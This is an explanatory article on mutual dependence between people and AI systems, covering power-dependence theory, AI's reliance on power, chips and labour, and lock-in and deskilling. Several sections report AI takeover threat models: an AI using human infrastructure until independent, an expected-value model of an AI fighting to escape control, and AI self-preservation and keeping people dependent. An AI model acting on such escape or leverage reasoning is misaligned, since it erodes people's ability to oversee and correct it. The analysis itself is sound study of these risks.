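# Mutual dependence between people and AI systems, and whether a system that relies on people has reason to keep them dependent

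## Two directions of dependence and three kinds of reason

People and artificial intelligence (AI) systems are mutually dependent when each supplies something that the other would do worse without. People provide the electricity, chips, repairs, money and legal permission that AI systems run on, and people and institutions come to rely on what the systems do. A common hope is that a system that needs people will treat them well, since nobody gains by ruining a supplier. The worry is that such a system has reason to make itself hard to give up, because people who cannot do without it will keep supplying it.

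### Butler's question

Both ideas are older than computers. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, set out the hopeful one in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler had been reading Charles Darwin, and he described machines as a new kingdom of life that people were breeding and that would eventually become the superior race. People would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and he thought it "reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly", because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young.

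Butler supported this with a thought experiment in which every animal in Great Britain except man died and a catastrophe cut off all traffic with other countries. The loss of human life would be fearful, and he thought machines would be as badly off, or worse, if mankind disappeared. The loss of foreign traffic matters because a country that could import meat and horses would suffer far less. Butler thought the comfort people could take from machines' dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and that people had an interest in bringing that day about. Being treated "kindly" may also amount to little, since he counted sheep among the animals that people treat well, though he remarked that machines at least could not eat us.

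He closed the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. He added that if people found this impossible, that would prove their servitude had begun.

Nine years later, Butler developed a darker version of the argument in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country whose people have destroyed most of their machines. The chapters titled "The Book of the Machines" present the treatise that persuaded them. Its fictional author holds that machines "serve that they may rule". They work for people only while people work for them, and they reward anyone who hastens their development. He then imagines that every machine is gone, including every knife and rag of clothing, along with the knowledge of how to make more, and reckons that humanity would be extinct in six weeks. In 1863 Butler had only said what would follow if people could not give up machines. The treatise's author asserts that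 they cannot, so he proposes destroying only the machines that people can spare.

How seriously Butler meant any of this is uncertain. In the preface to the second edition, he denied that he was laughing at Darwin and hinted that the chapters parodied a "specious misuse of analogy" in some other book. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, also describes an 1865 essay in which Butler took the opposite view, treating machines as extensions of the human body and not as a rival species. On that view, a machine is a person's tool rather than a separate party that could treat people kindly or unkindly.

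### What dependence means

Butler offered no way of telling who needs whom more. The sociologist Richard Emerson, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), supplied one. He began from the point that power belongs to a relation and not to a person, so that to call someone powerful is empty until one adds "over whom". He then equated each party's power with the other's dependence:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

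power of B over A = dependence of A on B

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A provides, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. That ease depends partly on what B would have to give up, so an alternative that would ruin B barely reduces dependence. Emerson left the question of exactly how the two factors combine to experiment. He defined power as the amount of resistance one party could overcome in the other, a potential that shows only when someone makes an unwelcome demand. As a single quantity, B's dependence on A is how much B would lose if A stopped supplying something, given B's alternatives.

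One of Emerson's examples is a home builder who needs a loan, and invented figures can show how the definition works. The builder will clear $40,000 on a house if she gets the loan. If her lender refuses, a second bank will lend her the same sum for $3,000 more in interest, so her dependence on the first lender is $3,000 rather than $40,000. The lender expects to earn $10,000 from her loan and could earn $9,500 from the next applicant, so its dependence on her is $500. The lender can worsen her terms by almost $3,000 before she leaves, while she can win less than $500 in better terms before it turns to the next applicant. Emerson called the difference between the two dependences a power advantage.

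If the second bank closed, the builder's dependence would jump to $40,000, even though her lender had done nothing to improve its service. If applicants became scarce instead, the lender's dependence would rise towards $10,000 and she could bargain. Emerson identified four ways in which an unequal relation may move back towards balance.

Two parties who need each other badly and equally still have a lot of power over each other, so mutual dependence can involve great pressure in both directions. This is why Emerson distinguished a close, exclusive pair from two casual friends, although both relationships may be perfectly balanced.

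The same equations apply to people and AI systems, with some care. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) lists memory, prediction, search, coordination and physical assistance among the things for which people may rely on AI, and data, energy, maintenance, evaluation, legal permission and social legitimacy among those for which AI may rely on people. However, the losses on the two sides have no common unit. The builder's and the lender's losses could be compared in dollars, but there is no similar way to compare a hospital's loss of its software with a data centre's loss of electricity, so a claim that "they need us more than we need them" is often less precise than it sounds. A company with a million subscribers loses almost nothing when one of them leaves but all its subscription income when they all do, so people together may have power over an AI system, or over its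 maker, that no single user has.

An AI system may also be unable to lose anything at all. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, a study of bargaining between people and AI, addresses this by treating a system's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, without making any claim about inner states. A system "loses" when it gets less of what it reliably acts to obtain. Where an AI system is only a tool without goals of its own, Mohseni treats the people who control it as the second party, which is close to Butler's second thought of 1865.

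Dependence is one source of leverage, which is the ability to withhold something the other party needs or to harm its interests. Withholding works only if the other party depends on what is withheld. Harming it doesn't require dependence, so a builder who can sue her lender has leverage even when the lender has many other applicants. Mohseni accordingly counts two sources of human leverage over AI (what people supply, and the harm they could do to the system's goals if cooperation broke down), and people could lose either one without losing the other.

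Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals include what is good for people. An aligned system would look after people even if it did not need them, whereas a system with no alignment would give them resources only in return for what they provide. The kindness that Butler predicted in 1863 is an exchange of this sort, like a farmer's care for a working horse.

### Use, trust and attachment

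People often confuse dependence on AI with other things that Emerson's definition separates from it, most commonly heavy use. A programmer may use an AI assistant all day and lose little if it vanished, because she can write the code herself. Someone who consults a system only twice a year may depend on it more, if nobody else will give that help. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is a study of real conversations with language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its coders judge dependency by whether the person still functions independently and has somewhere else to turn. They do not count very long conversations, extensive technical work, or a preference for AI while other resources remain available as signs of dependency by themselves.

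*Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a paper on software engineers, defines dependence differently, as functional, repeated use that may reduce independent thinking over time. The programmer who could do without her assistant might well count as dependent under this definition but hardly at all under Emerson's. Findings about "AI dependence" are therefore not always about the same thing, and a high figure for frequent use is weak evidence of how much people would lose if the system went away.

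The engineering study distinguishes dependence from overreliance, which it uses to mean trusting a system to do more than it can. In ordinary life, too, trust and dependence can exist without each other. A builder who can borrow only from a crook depends on a lender he doesn't trust, and a patient with a good doctor may trust a chatbot's medical advice without depending on it.

Emotional attachment is a feeling towards the system, and a person can be fond of a chatbot and manage well without it. *Who's in Charge?* therefore scores attachment on a separate axis. Attachment and dependence do occur together. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions (chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner), reports 25 co-occurrences of emotional dependence with relational harm, five of them involving attachment. These counts are small. One participant felt sad about confiding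 in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". This remark describes a lack of alternatives, which is half of Emerson's definition of dependence, and expresses no affection for the chatbot.

Frequent use may still be a symptom or a cause of dependence. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) named chronic use as one cause, along with efficiency and the habit of delegating, and the dependent participants reported using chatbots significantly more often. They also described distress when the chatbots were unavailable. This distress fits Emerson's idea of dependence better than hours of use do, though it is better evidence of how much people want the chatbot than of what alternatives they have.

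### Three meanings of "has reason to"

Who depends on whom can change without anyone intending it. Emerson imagined two children who have only each other to play with until a newcomer befriends one of them. That child now has an alternative and slowly comes to dominate the other, without any of the three necessarily understanding why. For a similar reason, the claim that an AI system "has reason to" keep people dependent is ambiguous. It can refer to the system's own plan, its maker's commercial interest, or a process of selection that spreads the systems people cannot give up.

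Only a goal-directed system, one that chooses actions for their expected effect on some goal, can plan to keep people dependent. It has reason to do so if their dependence would advance its goal. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites Omohundro's 2008 argument that sufficiently capable systems of this kind may develop incentives to preserve themselves and to acquire resources. People who cannot do without a system are unlikely to switch it off, so their dependence could serve both ends. But the system would need a goal that extends beyond its current task and some way to predict how people would behave if they had other options. A system that lacks these has no reason of its own to keep people dependent, however much they need it.

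The maker can have an interest in keeping people dependent even if the system has no goals. A company that rents out an AI system can gain when its customers find leaving expensive, much as the lender gained when the second bank closed, and it can use prices, contracts and file formats to make leaving expensive. It may also lose if customers foresee this and refuse to sign. Butler came near this explanation in *Erewhon*, where the treatise blames the rise of the machines on "man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes the joint evolution of people and machines in the novel as driven by market economics.

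Selection can work even if nobody plans it or sets out to profit from it. If people drop the systems they can give up, and keep, copy and build on the rest, systems that people cannot give up will become more common. Butler's letter made a similar point, saying that usefulness to man had played the part among machines that natural selection played among animals and plants. Lo and Zhao describe a present-day version, in which families of AI models replicate when companies deploy them or use them to train other models, vary through training, and compete for computing resources, capital and attention. A behaviour that leads to more copies can spread this way even if no system is trying to reproduce.

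Selection acts on what systems do, so Lo and Zhao use "aligned" in a narrower sense than the one above. They call a system aligned if it spends some of its own resources on a service to people, whatever its goals. They start from Butler's sentence about kindness, test it formally, and find that dependence on people is not enough by itself to favour helpful behaviour.

The answer can differ for each of the three kinds of reason, even when the product is the same. Suppose an office assistant stores a firm's records in a format no other program can read, and does nothing except complete each request as it arrives. The assistant has no plan to keep the firm dependent. Its maker still profits from the format, whether or not an engineer chose it for that purpose. And because firms that cannot leave renew, the format is more likely to survive into the next version than an equally good one that lets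 customers take their records elsewhere.

The interests of a system and its maker can also conflict. A system with far-reaching goals might gain from its users' dependence in a way that exposed its maker to lawsuits, which would give the maker reason to stop it. The causes Butler describes are buyers who want cheap goods and builders who keep improving the machines, although his phrase about serving in order to rule sounds as if he is accusing the machines of planning.

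The right policy depends on which of these is at work. Retraining the office assistant would not help the firm, because the assistant's goals play no part in keeping the records where they are. A legal duty to let customers export their records might help, but it would protect less well against a system that could find other ways to make itself necessary.

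## What AI systems need from people, and for how long

Butler thought that if mankind disappeared, machines would be at least as badly off as people would be without animals. Writers on AI still use a version of this thought experiment, in which everyone vanishes overnight but every power station, data centre and robot remains intact. Anything that then stops working must have needed people, and how long it takes to stop gives a rough idea of how much attention it needed.

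### Electricity, cooling and restarting

Without people, electricity would probably fail first, within about a day. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, SDStaff Una, a power-plant engineer, estimated how long North American power plants would run with nobody in the control room. The estimate appeared in The Straight Dope, a question-and-answer column, after the blackout of August 2003.

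| Type of plant | What would stop it | Estimated time unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Nobody to push coal onto the conveyor, or to answer a critical alarm every 1–3 hours | 12–18 hours for many plants |
| Natural gas | Falling pressure in the pipelines | 1–3 days, perhaps less |
| Nuclear | A fault that requires an operator's response | A few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric | Equipment failure | Days or weeks |

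The grid would fail before its sturdiest power plants did. Plants on a grid share the load, so when some drop out, the rest must carry more and may shut down too. Crump (2022), in *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*, describes this danger in Texas in February 2021, when a winter storm raised demand and froze power plants. The grid's frequency fell from its normal 60 hertz to below 59.4 before operators could disconnect enough customers.

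Una guessed that scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours and that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24. National Geographic likewise says fossil-fuel plants would stop within 24 hours without people to supply fuel. Una's figures date from when coal supplied about 51% of American electricity. Coal supplies much less now, so the grid might hold up better in the first hours, but the gas plants that replaced much of it rely on pipelines that may lose pressure within days.

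Cooling depends on the same power supply. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found in *Global Data Center Survey 2026* that the average data centre draws 1.52 kilowatts for every kilowatt its computers use, and cooling uses much of the extra 0.52 kilowatts. Backup generators would help only until their fuel ran out. A data centre next to a dam might keep running for days or weeks.

Restarting a grid takes even more human work than running one. In 2003 more than 265 power plants went down within a few hours, but engineers isolated a working "island" in western New York that supplied nearly 6,000 megawatts, and they used it to restart the rest of the grid days later. Una doubts that the island would have formed without the engineers. To do this job itself, an AI system would need a power supply that survived the blackout.

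### Repair and replacement chips

Besides electricity, a data centre needs technicians to replace failed pumps, cables and servers. A person usually has to do this work even when software predicts the failure. More than half of the operators whom Donnellan and colleagues surveyed in April and May 2026 had trouble finding qualified candidates. Operators trusted AI most with lower-risk tasks such as analysing sensor data and predicting which equipment will need maintenance, and they expected slightly less benefit from it than a year earlier.

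People also contribute to most outages through human error, according to Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026), which names failure to follow procedures as the leading cause of these errors. A data centre without people would therefore avoid some accidents, although Uptime Institute warns that more automation can cause problems too. It is hard to say how long a data centre would run with power but no people, but it would probably lose capacity gradually as parts wore out.

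Robots could in principle do the repairs. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most can do little useful work, and buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robotic arms that year, largely for car and electronics factories. People also build the robots, and Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, not counting those who make the parts.

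Chips would last longer than the electricity supply. An essay by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, puts the lifespan of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that most AI systems run on) at about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few key suppliers at each step, scattered across several countries. Much of what the suppliers' engineers know is not written in any manual, and other firms have found it difficult to copy.

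Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, presents a thought experiment about this kind of knowledge in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation with Cotra. Suppose every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the chip factories. If he is right, the existing chips would wear out long before new ones arrived.

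### Data, money and permission

A trained model can run without new data, so it would keep working if people stopped writing and labelling things for it, but it would slowly go out of date. Improving it still depends on people, who supply much of the research, along with examples and judgements of what counts as a good answer. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that progress would probably slow to a halt within weeks if AI agents had to do all AI research by themselves today. She is not certain, since nobody has any reason to run the experiment.

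In the thought experiment, an AI system would no longer need money or legal permission, because nobody would be left to charge for electricity or forbid a new data centre. While people are around, though, customers and investors pay for nearly everything else the system needs, and governments decide where its owner may build and operate. A court order or an unpaid bill could stop the system even if its power station was still working.

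AI systems have begun to meet some of these needs themselves. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a real café and a shop where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Such a manager can earn money from customers and apply for a licence, but an official still has to grant it.

### Self-sufficient AI

The best-known recent version of the thought experiment is Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems with enough chips, power plants, factories and robots to keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had already proposed something similar. Coinlive reports that he would call a system artificial general intelligence if, once it had robot bodies, it could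 continue civilisation after people disappeared.

Cotra's definition requires AI systems to grow as well as survive. A data centre that ran for three weeks beside a dam would not meet it, and neither would one that repaired itself for a century without growing. The systems would have to keep the power on and replace worn-out equipment. At first they might run more copies by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need more hardware. With current technology, that means mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and chips, and building more data centres and power plants. They would also have to find substitutes as materials ran short, and survive rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

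The physical equipment has to exist already. An AI system might be able to run power plants through robots, but if people had kept doing that work, the robots might not be there when they were needed. Cotra accepts this consequence because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work very soon after it becomes possible. She also expects a period when nobody will be sure whether the milestone has been reached, with a few people still doing odd jobs and no clear way to tell whether they could be replaced easily.

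In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She has since divided the path to self-sufficiency into stages, which she applies to both AI research and AI production, meaning everything from chip factories to power plants. At "adequacy", machines can produce something in a sector without people, however slowly. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing all the people would. At "supremacy", the sector would do better without people.

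Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts Cotra's median date for parity in AI production at mid-2032, which is more aggressive than her January forecast. A sector that produced nothing without people could not have reached parity, so her forecast implies that machines could keep AI production going by themselves by then. The Redwood author's median for a similar milestone, which also includes the ability to win wars, is late 2034.

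### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never arrives.

Lee bases much of this on earlier robots that seemed almost ready. Six years before the conversation, he wrote about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robots worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere. The company is much bigger now, but its robots are still far from everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs and thin profits held them back. Waymo's software for driverless taxis now works, but the company still needs years to build cars and get regulators' approval.

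Humanoid robots would face the same delays with harder tasks. A human hand has many touch sensors, can pick things up without crushing them, and heals when cut. Lee compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Even a robot with excellent hands would be of little use if its elbow motor wore out every week.

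Cotra thinks robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do, as she believes was true of self-driving cars. If AI systems became good enough to control existing robot bodies, they would have thousands to use, and manufacturers would have a reason to make many more. She expects one general-purpose system to learn mining, construction and maintenance together, as language models learned to write essays and code from the same broad training. She also thinks very intelligent systems might invent tiny self-copying machines, and so need few humanoid robots. Lee is more doubtful about how quickly that could happen.

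They disagree about tacit knowledge for a similar reason. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on what chip workers do, because the work is valuable, and expects systems without this training to learn by trial and error. Lee asks how much a company would gain, since replacing the workers in a chip factory would save their wages but might not make the factory run any faster. Cotra answers that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes them, can supply, so anything that helped build new factories sooner would pay. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects the bottleneck is expertise that is hard to write down, since chip makers have probably automated most of the routine work already.

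Lee's case is stronger for the many small jobs in the supply chain for chips. He expects companies to use cheap specialised machines for 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. Paying someone to carry parts to a robot costs a firm little. But in Cotra's thought experiment, production stops without that person. Ordinary cost-cutting could therefore automate almost everything and still leave AI unable to survive alone.

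Cotra and Lee would both watch progress in robotics. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years, Cotra would expect the robot path to take longer. She would also like graphs of how fast robot hands are improving, and a survey of which jobs in chip and power production people still do. Lee would change his mind if humanoid robots became cheap and easy to repair faster than he expects, even if their hands stayed poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Cotra would count specialised robots as progress if they took over more of the work, whereas Lee would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people were still essential.

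The figures for 2025 don't clearly favour either of them. Denain and Rivière find that humanoid production has been doubling every six months, which supports Cotra's view, but it started from a tiny base and most of the robots go to buyers who don't need them to work. If robots become useful enough to set off a surge in demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière estimate that factories could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, limited mainly by precision gears for the joints. Lee thinks replacing human labour might take 100 million to a billion robots. At 10 million a year, making even 100 million would take a decade. However, the production estimate assumes that people run the expansion and leaves out robots that help build robots, which could make it much faster.

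### Would killing everyone doom the AI too?

If AI systems cannot survive without people, a system that wants to survive has a reason not to kill them. AI Impacts makes this argument in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that everyone dying at once would probably kill the AI too, because no one would be left to run the power grid or supply chips.

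A very capable system might work out how to do all these jobs, but it couldn't be confident of success without practising. People could notice an AI making chips much more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals. This is a good point about secret preparations, but it is weaker if Cotra is right about the economics, because companies would then ask AI systems to run chip factories and power plants, and the practice would look like ordinary business.

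The argument also assumes that the AI has long-term goals. A system without them might not care whether it survived, though AI Impacts notes that it would have less reason to seize power. The essay acknowledges that an AI might still destroy itself along with everyone else, as some murderers do.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer a related objection in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think an AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure" for as long as it took to build something better. It could use existing robots to build robot factories, or existing laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed anyone. It also would not have to wait for a large population of minds, since a company can copy a trained model as many times as its computers allow.

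This reply mostly agrees with AI Impacts about timing, since killing everyone would still be a disaster for the AI until the new infrastructure works. But it denies that the need for people would last, and implies that a patient system could use people's help to end that need. Cotra adds that AI systems might take over the world while still relying on people for essential physical work.

Another response is that an AI might not need the grid or much industry. In one scenario, everyone has vanished, and a single AI with the ability of a brilliant engineer is running on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels can last about 30 years. The robots could collect more panels and chips from empty houses and data centres, repair each other, and run another copy of the AI on each chip they found. Chips kept cool and clean might last well beyond seven years. The AI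 would then have decades to learn to make new ones, and could use much simpler methods that are too slow to be profitable today, such as drawing circuits with an electron beam.

The panels in this scenario work without the grid, so they could still supply power after the power stations failed within days, although many home systems switch themselves off when the grid fails and somebody or something would have to rewire them. The scenario still looks doubtful, because the most capable AI systems now run in data centres, and one that needed a whole data centre could not run on a rooftop panel. It would need a power station, and would have only days to learn how to run it. But if a very capable system could run on a few scavenged chips, AI Impacts' conclusion would stop holding much sooner than one would expect from the state of the grid.

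The robots matter too, since somebody must build and connect them before the people disappear. One reader of the AI Impacts essay complained that it never considers how the AI might try to solve the problem, and so misses partial solutions. That is fair, but listing partial solutions doesn't show that an AI could carry them all out in time.

### Independence away from Earth

An AI might also stop needing people by leaving Earth. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, proposes that a capable system could build an industrial base in space, since machines need neither air nor farmland. Mars, for example, has carbon, hydrogen and oxygen as well as metals. The base would import precision parts from Earth at first, and the AI would learn to make them there over several decades or perhaps a century. For most of that time, the AI would gain from cooperating with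 people.

Potapov builds on a model by Saklakov that compares staying under human control with fighting to escape it. At each step, an AI under human control earns a reward *r* and faces a probability *p* that people will shut it down. Fighting removes that risk for a single cost *C*. The discount factor *γ* measures how much the AI values the next step compared with the present one. In a simple version,

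value of staying under control = *r* / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

value of fighting = *r* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*

With the invented values *r* = 1, *γ* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, staying under control is worth about 50 to the AI. Fighting is worth 100 minus the AI's losses from the fight, so it is the better option if those losses are less than about 50. If a base on Mars gradually lowered the risk of shutdown to *p* = 0.001, staying under control would be worth about 91, and fighting would be better only if the losses were less than about 9. An early fight would also bring large losses, because the AI would lose access to parts it could not yet make.

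But an AI with its own factories has less to lose on Earth, so a fight may do it less harm as the base grows. A late fight becomes more attractive if that harm shrinks faster than the risk of shutdown, and less attractive if it shrinks more slowly. Potapov presents the argument as qualitative and does not claim that it makes an AI benevolent. He also sees a problem of trust, because people who watched an AI prepare for independence might shut it down while they still could, and neither side could easily prove that it would keep a promise. Long missions would also need looser supervision, which weakens human control even without a fight.

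### Humanity, willing people and particular firms

An AI system can need many people without needing their consent. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, though nobody has made the detailed count she would like to see. She and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes every important decision and people wear cameras and earpieces so it can tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace people cheaply, although he hopes people would not put up with it.

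Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI systems would need. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks the jobs are too spread out for that, because a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile for the 1% of the work its machines can't do. The number matters because an AI might be able to bribe or threaten a few thousand people, but AI Impacts doubts that it could enslave or persuade everyone in today's supply chains, who live in many countries and would all have to cooperate.

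People are also more likely to have a choice about helping an AI when they know something it doesn't. An AI could direct an unwilling worker to replace a cable and check the result through a camera. It would find it harder to force an engineer to reveal a trick for adjusting a machine if it did not know the trick existed. People lose this advantage once the AI has learned what they know.

AI systems can need humanity without needing any particular person. By Emerson's measure, a data-centre operator depends very little on one technician if another can take over next week, and somewhat more when qualified staff are scarce. AI companies depend far more on TSMC, because no other firm could quickly replace its output. TSMC could lose any one of its engineers and keep making chips, but production would stop if all of them left together. The power that comes from being needed therefore belongs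 mostly to groups that can act together, and it shrinks as machines learn to do their work.

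## When people's reliance on AI becomes hard to reverse

As machines learn to do people's work, people may lose the ability to do it themselves. An organisation that adopts an AI system can usually drop it at first, because it still has the staff and equipment that did the work before. A few years later, dropping it may cost so much that the organisation keeps a system it no longer wants.

### How an insurer gets stuck

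Suppose an insurance company employs 100 people to assess home-insurance claims, then rents an AI system to help them. In the first year, the insurer could return to its old methods for about €500,000, mostly to move records and rearrange work. This is its exit cost, meaning what it must spend or give up to stop using the system and do the work another way. Over the next four years, 80 of the assessors leave and the insurer does not replace them. Going back would now take nine months of hiring and training and cost €8 million, so the insurer depends on the system far more than it did in the first year, even though the system has not improved.

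The insurer picked this system because a rival product was six months late. Since then it has redesigned its claim forms and fraud checks around the system, so the rival would be awkward to adopt. If the rival had been ready first, the insurer would probably be using it and would find this system awkward to adopt. Path dependence means that early events, including accidental ones, affect which options are easy to adopt later. It does no harm by itself, since it hardly matters which of two equally good products arrived first.

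Lock-in occurs when exit costs keep people in an arrangement they would otherwise leave. Suppose the system begins to make more mistakes, and the insurer works out that switching to human assessors would save it €1 million a year. That is €5 million over five years, but leaving costs €8 million, so the insurer stays. It would have left if leaving still cost what it did in the first year. An insurer that is happy with its system can have high exit costs without being locked in, and it may not notice how high they are until it wants to leave.

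Enfeeblement is the loss of skill through disuse. The 20 assessors who remain used to judge from photographs whether a storm or years of neglect had damaged a roof. Now they mostly approve what the system suggests, and when they have to decide alone, they are slower and miss more. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls this deskilling and reserves the word for skills a person once had. The 80 assessors who left may be as skilled as ever, but their skill no longer helps the insurer. A recruit who learns the job with the system always switched on may never acquire the skill.

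These cases need different remedies. *AI as Teammate* recommends bringing back the practice that AI displaced, which might be enough for the 20 remaining assessors. The recruit needs a teacher, so the insurer must still have someone who can teach.

Enfeeblement makes it harder to leave an AI supplier, but even an insurer with excellent assessors could be stuck with one if no other program could read its records. An insurer whose assessors had lost their skills could still switch easily if several good suppliers offered the same service.

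### Able to stop, but unable to afford it

The insurer can legally cancel its contract at any time, and an administrator can disconnect the system in a minute. But without it, the 20 remaining assessors could settle only 400 of the 2,000 claims that arrive each week, even if they still worked at their old speed. After ten weeks, 16,000 households would be waiting, some of them with holes in their roofs. The insurer's directors will therefore tolerate a lot of problems with the system before they stop using it.

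The more it costs to leave the system, the more harm the directors will tolerate. In the first year, abandoning it made sense once the insurer expected it to do more than €500,000 of avoidable harm. After four years, the expected harm has to be 16 times as great. The directors would still disconnect a system that threatened to bankrupt the insurer. High exit costs therefore weaken people's control most when a system is moderately harmful, or when nobody is sure how harmful it is.

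The €8 million estimate also depends on having nine months to prepare. If the supplier closed overnight, the insurer would have to pay for the backlog as well as the hiring. Losing a service suddenly can be much more disruptive than leaving it in an orderly way. A hospital cannot go long without electricity, but it may be able to change electricity companies with a few weeks of paperwork.

Suppliers may profit from high exit costs, but they don't always create them. Here the insurer created most of them itself when it saved on wages by no longer employing the people who could have replaced the system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating work to AI does not by itself mean that people have permanently lost control, since they may keep the right to decide, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.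 The insurer kept the right to decide but gave up its options for replacing the system.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill through using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer if not removed. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen during the examination.

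Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced this software at the end of 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with ones from the three months before the software arrived. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was almost 28 years.

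Before they had the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it (145 of 648). If the whole difference came from lost skill, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients the doctors would miss adenomas they would have found a few months earlier. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

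But the comparison was not randomised, and the software was not the only change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the doctors might have missed more growths because they were tired or short of time. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent looking, which would have helped to test this.

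The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. That could explain why the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients with the software on, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. However, the later unaided group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on how AI is changing the role of human judgement, also objects that neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced ones fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas per examination did drop by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study may have been too small to tell whether that was chance. Detection of advanced adenomas barely changed, so any loss of skill may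 have mainly affected detection of less dangerous growths.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether they had only changed their habits. A doctor who expects the software to point things out may search less carefully when it is off. A habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but if a cyberattack suddenly took the software down, patients examined that day could still get a less careful search.

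A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres across.

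| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from the first in either group. This trial was not randomised either, and the less experienced doctors had nearly two years to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The results for the experienced doctors are also compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so the trial cannot rule out a drop almost as large as the Polish one.

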